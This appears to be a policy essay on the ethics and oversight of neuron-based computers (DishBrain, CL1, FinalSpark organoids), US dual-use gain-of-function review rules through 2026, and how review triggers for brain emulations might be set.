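To make a living-neuron computer, technicians grow a flat layer of neurons or place organoids on a chip covered in tiny electrodes. Some electrodes send pulses into the cells to represent information, such as the position of a ball. Others record when the cells fire, and software turns that activity into an action, such as moving a paddle. The software then sends the cells a signal that depends on the result. Neurons strengthen or weaken their connections in response to activity, so this feedback can change how they behave next time.

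Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used this method to build DishBrain, a system in which neurons played a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, an Australian company. Most chips held either 800,000 cells from the brains of mouse embryos or about a million human cells grown from stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells through which electrode was active and how fast it pulsed. Activity in some areas of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

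When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a regular burst of pulses lasting a tenth of a second. When it missed, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction. The team chose this feedback to test the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should change their firing to avoid the unpredictable stimulation.

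The team compared 239 sessions of 20 living cultures playing the game with 160 control sessions. The controls used chips containing only nutrient fluid, living cells that moved the paddle without any information about the ball, or simulations driven by random noise. Only the cultures that played with full information and feedback improved between the first five minutes and the next fifteen. Human cells started worse than the chips without cells but finished better than every control group.

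The improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance (*t* = 10.44 for human cells and 6.15 for mouse cells), but the cells still played poorly. The team counted anything over three hits in a row as a long rally, and the cultures seemed to have to relearn the game in each session.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether feedback mattered. Cultures that received the usual feedback improved, but cultures did not improve when they received signals about the ball's position and missing it had no consequence. A mouse that changed its behaviour to avoid electrical pulses would give a vet some reason to suspect discomfort. The same change is weak evidence of discomfort in a flat layer of cells, because ordinary changes in the strength of connections could produce it without any feeling.

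### The argument over "sentience"

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and the paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not require the cells to feel anything. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, notes that some people use "sentience" for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. Seth avoids the word for that reason.

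Thirty scientists objected in the same journal with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which defended researchers' negative reaction to the paper and questioned its central claim to have shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, who had no stake in the study, had already responded less critically in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study*. She thought the work was robust and interesting but not surprising, and described what the cells did as simple circuit responses.

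Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" to make the claim sound smaller. In their branch of theoretical biology, everyday words such as "surprise" and "belief" have narrow mathematical meanings, and they were using "sentience" the same way. They had posted a preprint in 2021 and added a clear definition after other scientists commented on it. They suggested that future papers include glossaries, and said they had discussed the term with independent ethicists.

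The critics have the better case about the title, because far more people see a title than a definition, and many of them would assume that the cells could suffer. Readers who checked the definition would not have been misled. The dispute also shows why a review gate shouldn't depend on the words a team uses. A rule covering research on "sentience" would have applied to DishBrain, but a team with a more worrying system could have avoided review by calling it "synthetic biological intelligence", the label Cortical Labs prefers. An outsider can more easily check whether a system gives its cells feedback.

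### Neurons for sale and rent

Cortical Labs has since turned its research into a product, the CL1, which keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that the company shipped the first 115 in 2025 and charges as little as $20,000 per unit for racks of 30. Customers can also use the internet to run programs on neurons kept by the company. By March 2026, Cortical Labs had unveiled a small data centre of CL1s in Melbourne and was building another in Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026).

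The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out organoids about the size of grains of sand (Adam, 2025, *The computers that run on human brain cells*). Scientific American reported that the rent was $500 a month when the service launched, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics put it at around $1,000 in 2026. Users write programs that stimulate the organoids and record their responses. They can also train the cells partly by exposing them to dopamine and serotonin, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*. ScienceBlog reports that nine universities received free accounts and that FinalSpark has connected the platform to a language model that designs and runs experiments on its own.

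Both companies promote the idea of efficient computing. On its website, FinalSpark (2023) contrasts the 20 watts that a human brain uses with the 10 megawatts that silicon would need to match it. The companies' products are far from that efficiency. Jacobs reports that a full rack of CL1s uses 850 to 1,000 watts, about as much as one mid-range server with graphics processors.

The learning results are still modest, but the tasks are becoming more varied. More than 40 million people have watched a clip of Cortical Labs' neurons playing the video game Doom. In *The disembodied brain cells playing video games* (Barnes, 2026), Kagan says the cells play like a beginner who has never seen a computer, although they can shoot and look for enemies. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, October 2026) describes HIVE, a Cortical Labs system that connects 15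 CL1s. The linked units divided tasks among themselves and did them more accurately and efficiently.

Researchers at the University of Bristol have used organoids to tell Braille letters apart. A robot scanned each letter by touch, and software converted the signals into patterns of electrical stimulation for the organoids. A second program then tried to identify the letter from the organoids' activity. It was right about 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with several combined, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, credits the organoids with more than this experiment supports. They responded differently to different letters, but the software learned which response went with which letter.

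### Ethicists inside the project

The Braille work is an example of organoid intelligence, a research programme that aims to build computers from organoids. Lena Smirnova and colleagues, including some of the DishBrain team, set out the programme in 2023. They also proposed "embedded ethics", in which teams of ethicists, scientists and members of the public would identify ethical problems as the research progressed and use what they learned to shape the next experiments.

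This resembles the Human Brain Project's rapporteur system, except that the teams would include members of the public, who might ask questions that neither the scientists nor the ethicists had considered. Like the rapporteurs, the teams would have no power to stop an experiment.

Embedded ethics also requires a project for the ethicist to join. In August 2024, the US National Science Foundation announced $14 million for research that included "ethical biocomputing", and such a funder could require an embedded ethicist in every team. But a customer who rents organoids with a credit card has no grant and may not have a team. In November 2025, a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers called for a continuing international process to monitor and guide organoid research. This process could track companies as well as universities, but without legal powers it could only advise them.

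### What the committees reviewed

Kagan and colleagues reported in 2022 that an animal ethics committee in Melbourne had approved the DishBrain experiment's work on mice. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later comparison of DishBrain cultures with artificial learning systems, cites the same approval. This approval concerned the pregnant mice and the embryos that supplied the cells. The 2022 paper's ethics statement does not address the welfare of the cultures once they were on the chip.

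The team relied on material transfer agreements for the human cells. These are contracts under which one institution lets another use its cells. Both cell lines originally came from the foreskins of newborn boys, so any consent must have come from their parents. The contracts don't show whether those parents would have expected the cells to be used to play a video game.

The same question arises for commercial systems. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that donors often agree to a broad range of unspecified research and that stem cells can stay in storage for years, so a laboratory may use them in ways nobody foresaw. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) discusses alternatives to this broad consent, such as asking donors to consent to a specific use or going back to them as plans change. It also raises the question of whether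 donors who withdraw should be able to withdraw the organoids too.

Better consent would be fairer to donors, but it wouldn't protect the cells if they could suffer, because a donor might agree to an experiment that caused an organoid pain. Consent could still matter for human brain emulation, because someone who donates their brain for medical research may not expect a company to rent out the resulting emulation.

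The review stages designed for medical research therefore seem to have covered only the source of the cells. Under the ISSCR's guidelines, human neurons in a dish remain exempt even when connected to a game, and the CL1 reached the market without any known review of what its neurons might experience. British law would not have required such a review either.

Embodiment and feedback also do not appear to have triggered extra review. The Nuffield Council's list of features that deserve closer attention includes a connection that lets neural tissue interact with the outside world. DishBrain had this in 2022, and systems that control robots have it now. But the list dates only from 2026, and no company has to follow it.

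### The developers' defence

Developers argue that their systems are far too simple to raise concerns about suffering. Kagan and colleagues describe the wiring of their flat cultures as "incredibly simple" compared with that of even small animals with three-dimensional brains. Like organoids, DishBrain's cultures had more cells than a fruit fly's brain but far less organisation. They also had no sense of body position and showed little sign of lasting memory.

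Organoids also lack most of what makes a brain. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with researchers in the field, compares them to a broom closet or stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper. Ishida and colleagues think fears of imminent consciousness exaggerate what organoids can do and distract from real problems, such as consent and privacy.

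Kagan is a lead author of that paper and has a commercial interest in the answer. The argument is still convincing for present systems, and people without that interest, such as Spires-Jones, also see only simple circuits.

The defence will weaken as the systems grow. Fifteen linked CL1s are more complex than one, though still not a brain, and customers will want whatever works best. Ishida and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that researchers measure morally relevant traits at each new level of complexity, paying particular attention to organoids designed to reproduce the reward pathways that suffering might require. This would be a form of staged review if someone outside the company saw the measurements and could act on them. Otherwise the company would have to decide for itself when its product had become a problem.

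The same paper also argues that flat cultures and organoids differ in degree, and that some flat cultures can produce quite complex activity. A rule written only for organoids would cover FinalSpark's service but not the CL1.

### Checking what a customer does

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that FinalSpark does not require customers to say what they plan to do with its organoids. It is less clear what Cortical Labs asks of its online users, but the company's website advertises the technology as available "to anyone", with no need for a specialised laboratory. If a researcher rented neurons from home, their university might never find out, and the same would be true if they rented an emulated mouse.

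However, renting also makes supervision easier. Every instruction to a rented organoid passes through the provider's computers, so the provider could record all stimulation, block certain patterns and suspend accounts. A company that rented out emulations could do the same, and could track how much simulated time each customer's emulated mice spent in painful conditions. Limits built into the platform would be especially useful when a language model runs the experiments, because a person may not be checking each step.

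A provider that did this alone might lose customers to a competitor that asked fewer questions, so the requirement would have to apply to all providers, and it would have to cover sales too. A buyer who keeps a CL1 in a private laboratory is hard to supervise, but the neurons last six months at most, so whoever supplies the next batch can ask how the buyer used the last one. An emulation never needs replacing, so a company that sells the file can set conditions only at the sale. After that, the buyer can keep running it or copy it for someone else.

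## Dual-use research review and its two-part trigger

Some research on dangerous microbes could be used either to prevent an epidemic or to cause one. The United States has reviewed such dual-use research since 2012, and for most of that time a project needed special review only if it met two conditions. It had to involve an agent on a short list of dangerous microbes and toxins, and it had to be likely to produce one of several listed outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or easier to spread. In July 2026 the government dropped the list of agents, kept a list of outcomes and prohibited federal funding for the riskiest experiments.

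A two-part trigger could suit brain emulation because the first part depends on a simple fact about the project. Most researchers can rule themselves out in a minute, and only the rest have to think about what their experiment might do.

### From a publication dispute to a funding ban

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out some details, then changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. The work led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. But the dispute came too late to affect the experiments, because the altered viruses already existed.

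The government then wrote a series of policies that moved review to an earlier point.

| Year | Trigger | Who decides at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 listed agents and one of seven listed outcomes | The funding agency, which checks its own grants |
| 2014 | The same | The funding agency, after the researcher and institution have assessed the project |
| 2017 | Work likely to involve a pathogen enhanced so that it could cause a pandemic | The funding agency, advised by a panel at the US health department |
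| 2024 | A longer list of agents plus a listed outcome, or an enhanced pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, advised by a department's panel on the pandemic pathogens |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven listed outcomes and possible serious harm to society | The funding agency, advised by a single federal panel |

There was also a funding pause, from 2014 to the end of 2017, on new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that NIH was lifting the pause and adding an extra layer of review.

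The 2024 policy never took effect. NIH (2025) announced in January 2025 that it would apply the policy from 6 May. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it, and NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) stopped new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order defined it as dangerous if it could produce a listed outcome with serious consequences for society. The order set a 120-day deadline for a new policy, which arrived more than ten months late.

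### From self-identification to a federal panel

Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a project goes through up to five steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project might produce a listed outcome with serious consequences, and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and an institutional committee weigh the risks and benefits before applying for money. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest.
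3. If the funder is interested, the researcher and committee write a full assessment and a risk-mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment where necessary, and can add safeguards such as better cybersecurity or limits on who enters the laboratory.
4. The federal panel reviews the plan, if possible within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funder.
5. Once the work starts, the committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.

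The 2014 policy had a similar sequence, except that the funder reviewed the plan. The main change in 2026 is that no federal agency may fund a project that seeks a listed outcome, or carries a "substantial risk" of one, if the consequences could be serious. The panel reviews only less certain cases, in which experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that a mitigation plan has to keep a project out of the prohibited category and can't be used to get prohibited work approved.

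If a funded project unexpectedly moves into the prohibited category, the researcher must stop at once and tell the institution and funder within 24 hours. The rules for organoids in a dish don't require researchers to stop in a comparable situation.

### A review panel that may not exist yet

By late November 2026 the new policy was official, but the review it describes did not seem to be operating. The government had until 18 October to set up the panel. One part of the policy gives agencies until 17 November to publish their guidance, while another gives them until mid-January. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the agency had already paused would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were ready. Neither the panel nor those requirements appear to have been announced.

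Some researchers have therefore been waiting since mid-2025 for a review that nobody can carry out. American embryo research had the same problem after 1979, when federal rules required approval from a board that had expired.

### Few projects reached the top

The 2017 framework is the best test of escalation, because it ran for more than seven years. By early 2023 the health department's panel appears to have reviewed only three or four projects. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the framework set no standard for when a project was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen. Funders had to interpret the phrase themselves to decide which projects to send to the panel.

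Such a low count could mean that very dangerous projects are rare, or that the lower levels failed to refer them to the top panel, which can't correct mistakes about projects it never sees. A case from the earlier funding pause gives some reason to suspect that projects were not referred when they should have been. In 2016 an informal committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that members discussed whether the proposal needed stricter scrutiny, then let it through on assumptions they had not checked. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of this research, and one case can't show how often such committees made mistakes.

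Self-identification has a similar weakness, because a researcher who answers "no" can apply for the money straight away and avoid weeks of paperwork and a possible refusal. Most scientists probably answer honestly, but an honest person can still underestimate the risks of an experiment they badly want to do.

The 2026 policy is meant to change these incentives. An official at the institution must certify each application, and the funder must check the researcher's answer. Each year, the panel may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers, where any missed projects would be. After a false answer, a researcher or institution can lose federal funding for up to five years. According to Mondaq, a false answer could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. That law lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, an arrangement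 similar to the one Chomanski proposed for abused emulations.

The audits may cover few projects or lack depth. The policy sets a maximum of 25% but no minimum, and NIH alone funds thousands of new projects a year, so a part-time panel could hardly examine a quarter of them closely. But the panel must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which would make it easier to see how many projects reach the highest level of review.

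### Vague scope and suspended grants

Scientists mainly complain that the rules are too broad and too vague. The list of agents had limited the rules' scope, but it had gaps. In 2012 it included no coronaviruses, although SARS had killed hundreds of people less than a decade earlier. In the commentary *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the move away from a list because no list can cover everything biologists might do.

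Without a list, every institution with federal life sciences funding has to assess all its life sciences research, including work on microbes that nobody considers dangerous. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, calls the earlier policies "complex and subjective" and the new one a "single, clear standard". The new policy puts the rules in one place, but two competent virologists could easily disagree about whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, which means a ban, or only a "non-trivial likelihood", which means a review.

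The 2025 pause had already shown how much research a broad definition can cover. NIH's infectious disease institute had to list projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the institute's staff made a list and then "inappropriately" removed the projects they judged not to qualify. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, says this added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe, including some that aimed to weaken the bacterium.

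These accounts are compatible. The staff identified the projects they considered dangerous, while Memoli wanted every project that might be. A brief pause on the longer list would have been defensible if someone had reviewed the projects quickly and let the safe ones resume. But NIH's second *Implementation Update* (2025) had already ruled out exceptions for projects the agency judged to meet the definition, and the new policy was still a year away. In July 2025 ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, led a letter protesting the suspension of dozens of grants.

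ASM repeated the complaint when the new policy came out. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other specialists warn that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy does allow work on essential medicines and vaccines, and a declared emergency can qualify a project for review within 30 days. But a vaccine researcher may not know at the start whether an experiment will count as essential.

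The lesson for emulation research is to decide how to handle borderline projects before anyone has to pause one. For example, a rule could limit a pause to 60 days, after which the project may continue unless the reviewer has given a written reason to stop it.

### What private money escapes

All these policies depend mainly on federal funding. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reported that during the 2014 pause, the government asked researchers without federal money to "voluntarily pause" their work. It had no grants to withhold from them.

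The 2026 policy goes further by requiring a university that receives any federal life sciences money to also look for risky projects funded from other sources and report them once a year. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, although ignoring them could hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The policy acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation. In mid-November, a newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described this as a matter for a working group to explore.

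For brain emulation, this approach would cover most university laboratories, even when a donor paid for the project. It would not cover a startup funded only by private investors.

### An emulation trigger, as an illustration

None of these policies covers brain emulation, because an emulation isn't a microbe or a toxin. The 2026 policy also doesn't cover most purely computational research. A scientist may generally design a new agent in software, and review begins when they plan to make it in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology, without a ban on funding it. Treating software differently is reasonable when the main danger comes from a physical microbe, but an emulation might suffer while running on a computer.

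The following two-part trigger for emulation is an illustration, not an existing rule or a published proposal. The first part would be a system of a listed scale, such as an emulation with more than a million neurons. The second would be one of three listed outcomes:

- The team closes the loop by connecting the emulation to a real or simulated body.
- The team adds a working pain pathway.
- The team lets outsiders run copies.

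Suppose a team emulates five million neurons of a mouse's brain and feeds the model recorded signals. The model is large enough to meet the first part of the trigger, but it has no body or pain pathway and no one else can run it. It therefore doesn't meet the second part and needs no special review. A year later the team wants to connect it to a simulated mouse that can walk and bump into things, which would meet both parts. The lead researcher declares the change, and a university committee helps write a plan that limits the simulated time and requires a log of every run. Because the project has reached the highest level, the funder sends the plan to a national panel before the first run. Connecting a model of a fly's wiring to a video game also closes the loop, but that model is below the size threshold, so it needs no special review.

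This trigger would be easier to apply than the original. A virologist has to predict what an altered virus will do and may be wrong, but an emulation team knows whether it is about to connect a body, and an inspector can check the software. It would therefore be clear whether the rule applies, though the panel would still have to consider whether the emulation can suffer, which is uncertain.

But requiring both parts would also miss a large emulation that has no body or deliberately added pain pathway and is in pain only because its makers tuned it badly. The rule modelled on the 14-day limit would catch it, because its neuron count alone would be enough. A sensible compromise would require a short report on every emulation above the threshold and reserve the national panel for those that also meet the second part. A full set of review stages would need more than one threshold.

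### Whom the review protects

Dual-use review protects people outside the project from its results, whereas welfare review would protect the emulation from the people running it, and this difference affects nearly every step.

A virologist has a personal reason to take the risk seriously, because an accident could infect laboratory staff. An emulated mouse's pain would not harm the research team, so self-identification would be less reliable for emulation and outside checks more important.

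Mistakes would also be harder to discover. A pathogen that escapes can make people ill, and doctors may trace the illness to its source. An emulation could suffer for years without affecting anything outside the computer, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from the absence of reported accidents.

Many of the usual safeguards would be useless as well. Locked doors and strict cybersecurity can stop a dangerous microbe, or the instructions for making it, from getting out, but they do nothing for an emulated mouse in pain and may make its situation worse by keeping out anyone who might notice. Useful precautions would change the experiment itself, for example by shortening runs or using a model without pain pathways.

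Reviewers would also have to weigh risks and benefits differently for emulations. The public bears the risk of research on dangerous microbes but may also get a vaccine, whereas an emulated mouse would bear all the harm of a painful experiment and get nothing in return. Animal research committees are more used to this imbalance, so a panel for emulations would need people with that experience as well as security experts.

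### Misuse of emulated people

Some risks from emulation are dual-use, and the most serious ones involve emulated people, who are still hypothetical. A stolen emulation file might contain everything the original person remembered. A thief could run it to look for passwords or business secrets, or use it to impersonate the person to their family. Changing passwords, as victims of ordinary data theft can do, would not change the memories in the stolen copy.

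Worse, an interrogator could question the emulation, restore its saved state and try another approach, thousands of times, until one worked. They could then use that approach on the original person, if that person had survived being scanned. A company might also copy a skilled worker without permission and run the copies as unpaid labour. If the copies are conscious, each of these crimes has at least two victims, the original person and the copy.

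Smaller emulations could also have hostile uses. For example, an army might use an emulated insect brain to steer a drone, the sort of application the Human Brain Project's opinion on dual use was meant to cover. The emulated insect's welfare would be a separate question from the safety of people on the ground.

Security measures from dual-use biology would be useful here. A laboratory could encrypt a person's brain scan, limit access to it and tell reviewers before sharing it. The review would have to happen before the laboratory shared the scan. A trigger based only on running an emulation would come too late, because anyone with a good enough scan might later build the emulation themselves.

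But strict security could also hide abuse, since a laboratory that keeps thieves away from an emulated person can also keep inspectors away. The 2026 policy offers a partial solution. It instructs institutions to protect sensitive information when they share it with committee members, for instance through non-disclosure agreements. An inspector of emulations could work under a similar agreement, as long as it allowed them to report suspected mistreatment to a regulator.

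## Which features of an emulation could trigger review

The two-part trigger modelled on dual-use review starts at a million neurons, which is easy to check. A rule could also depend on the species copied, the share of its brain covered, the model's biological detail, its circuits for pain and reward, how closely it matches the original, how long it runs, or whether it learns, has a body or uses a person's data. The choice matters because existing models score high on some of these features and low on others. One of the most detailed worm models has 136 neurons and a body, while the largest recent model of a mouse's cortex has about nine million neurons and no body. It isn't obvious which should worry a reviewer more.

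### Seven models to test the triggers on

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, represents all of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. Modellers can give each neuron more or less detail. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from the brain to the simulated body. *Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) presents a model of 279 neurons in which forces on the body also change the brain's activity.

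BAAIWorm has fewer neurons but much more detail. It was published in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The model divides each neuron into many compartments, short stretches with their own voltage, and includes 14 types of ion channel. Its neurons drive 96 simulated muscles, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense next. The simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag but does little else.

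Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 fruit fly neurons using the FlyWire connectome. They treated every neuron as the same simple unit. It rests at −52 millivolts, its voltage moves up or down when connected neurons fire, and it fires when it reaches −45. One neuron's effect on another depends on the number of synapses between them multiplied by a constant, the only number the team adjusted. Nobody trained the model, yet stimulating its sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron for feeding in every run. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring.

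In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected this emulated brain to a simulated body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) explains that the team combined existing models, including a fly body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The simulated fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on its antennae, and then eats.

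Blue Brain's 2015 circuit modeled a small block of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons, each with a detailed branching shape. A much larger model from 2025 covers the whole mouse cortex and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) reports that it has 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped lead the work, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments.

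| Model | Neurons | Share of the animal's neurons | Detail of each neuron | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | 302 | All | Adjustable | Brain drives body, no feedback |
| Dynamic Worm | 279 | 93% | Simple | Yes, with feedback |
| BAAIWorm | 136 | 45% | High | Yes, with feedback |
| Fly model, 2024 | 127,400 | 91% | Very simple | No |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | As above, plus a model of vision | About 91% | Very simple | Yes, with feedback |
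| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | Far below 1% | High | No |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 13% | High | No |

Arkhipov and Shiu co-wrote the survey with Zanichelli and colleagues, so it is not an independent check on Arkhipov's or Shiu's work.

### Species, neuron count and share of the brain

A reviewer can identify an emulation's species by asking which animal's tissue supplied the wiring and cell data. Species would be the natural trigger under Sandberg's principle, which gives a copy the same protection as the animal. But modellers often mix species. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which describes a successor to the 2015 circuit, reports that the team filled gaps in the data on young rats with data from mice and from adult animals. OpenWorm's modellers had to infer the properties of many ion channels from other organisms. A team could therefore avoid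 a rule on mice by adding enough data from other species to dispute that its model counts as a mouse. The simplest remedy is to treat a mixed model as the most protected species that contributed to it.

Neuron count is a rough guide to how much a brain can do, and presumably to how much it might feel, but it can rank animals differently from the law. A zebrafish larva has fewer neurons than an adult fruit fly, yet British and European law protects the fish and not the fly. Any threshold high enough to exempt flies would also exempt these fish. The count can also be unclear. Eon reports approximately 140,000 neurons for its brain model, while the original paper reports 127,400. A team could also stay below a threshold by merging similar neurons or by splitting one brain between two linked programs. To prevent such splitting, a rule should count the neurons in all programs that exchange signals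 with each other.

A nearly complete brain is more likely than a block of cortex to contain whatever produces experience. But the survey's definition of a whole brain, 95% of the neurons, is too strict to serve as a trigger because only OpenWorm meets it. The fly model falls short by about four percentage points, and that gap seems unlikely to determine whether it can feel.

Which neurons a team leaves out matters more than how many. The cerebellum, which coordinates movement, holds more than half of a mouse's neurons, and people born without one are still conscious. A team could leave it out, report that its model covers only about 40% of the brain's neurons, and still include everything that produces pain. A trigger based on the share of neurons modeled should therefore be low, perhaps a quarter.

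### Biological detail

The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues rates models on several scales of detail. On the scale for neurons, a model that treats each neuron as a single point ranks below one that divides it into compartments. Other scales cover cell-type variety and neuromodulation, which is the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond, for example when an animal is hungry or frightened. A reviewer could determine most of these scores from the model's code.

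Whether a more detailed emulation is more likely to be sentient depends on whether functionalism is true. If it is, the fly model's simple units might be enough, but if it is false, as Mandelbaum's argument suggests, even BAAIWorm's ion channels may be too coarse to matter. The fly model's simplifications do affect its predictions. It leaves out neuromodulation, and it wrongly predicted that neurons called Usnea play no part in feeding. When Shiu and colleagues blocked the production of certain signalling molecules in real Usnea neurons, flies behaved as they do when those neurons are silent. This suggests that leaving out neuromodulation caused the error.

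An emulation's level of detail is too easy to game as a trigger for review. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that modellers can often merge a neuron's compartments while keeping its responses nearly the same, and that there is no established rule for how many compartments are adequate. If review started at 100 compartments per neuron, teams would use 99 and get nearly the same results. The threshold would also push teams towards simpler models that may be no less able to suffer.

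### Pain, reward and learning

Circuits for pain and reward are the most direct evidence on the list, because suffering presumably depends on them. To find them, a reviewer would trace the connections from sensory neurons with known functions and see which cells respond. This has worked in the fly model, at least for taste, which is much simpler than pain. Sugar-sensing neurons in the model activate feeding, and bitter-sensing neurons suppress it. Hundreds of the model's neurons respond to sugar, but only two also respond to bitter tastes.

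The same experiments show how an honest declaration could be wrong. Earlier research had suggested that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracts flies to weakly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and tests on living flies confirmed it. A team filling in a form the year before might have listed these neurons under reward.

A team could stay below this trigger by leaving out the pain-sensing neurons or by never looking for them, which is harder to detect. A model built from a whole connectome includes all the animal's circuits, whether or not anyone has labelled them. The mouse cortex model is a borderline case because it must include areas that help process pain in a living mouse, but it has no detailed sensory input, so no signal resembling an injury reaches them. A rule should therefore require teams to report pain circuits that came with the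 connectome as well as any they added.

A reviewer can check for learning by comparing connection strengths before and after a run. If an animal learns to avoid something after one bad experience, that is some reason to think the experience mattered to it. But DishBrain's cultures changed their behaviour in response to feedback, and they almost certainly felt nothing. A system could also feel without learning, since a person who can't form new memories still feels pain.

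None of the recent whole-brain or whole-cortex models learns much. The mouse cortex model can't change its own connections, and Eon Systems describes learning as "largely missing" from its fly model. Learning has appeared in models of smaller pieces of brain. For example, researchers have used the successor to the 2015 rat circuit model to study how synapses change. A team could avoid the trigger by freezing the connections during each run, adjusting them afterwards and starting the next run with the new values, so the rule would have to count changes between runs.

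### A body

A simulated body would count for this trigger only if it also sends signals back to the brain, as the bodies of BAAIWorm and Eon's fly do and OpenWorm's doesn't. A body matters because pain normally prompts an action, such as pulling a foot away from something sharp, so pain would be less useful in a model that can't act. But the lack of a body is only weak evidence that a model can't feel pain, since the paralysed animal in the US principles can't act either and may still feel pain.

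Eon's account shows how limited the connection between an emulated brain and its body can be. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon uses a handful of them. Two neurons steer, for example, and another type sets the speed. Software that has learned to imitate real flies then moves the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and the emulated fly's vision is still somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences behaviour.

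The launch announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, had described the behaviours as driven by the emulated brain's own circuits. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, publicly called the video misleading. He argued that researchers have mapped the fly's wiring but not measured the electrical and molecular behaviour of most of its neurons, which may take years or decades. His criticism is fair as it applies to the word "upload". Eon concedes much of it in its longer account, saying the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

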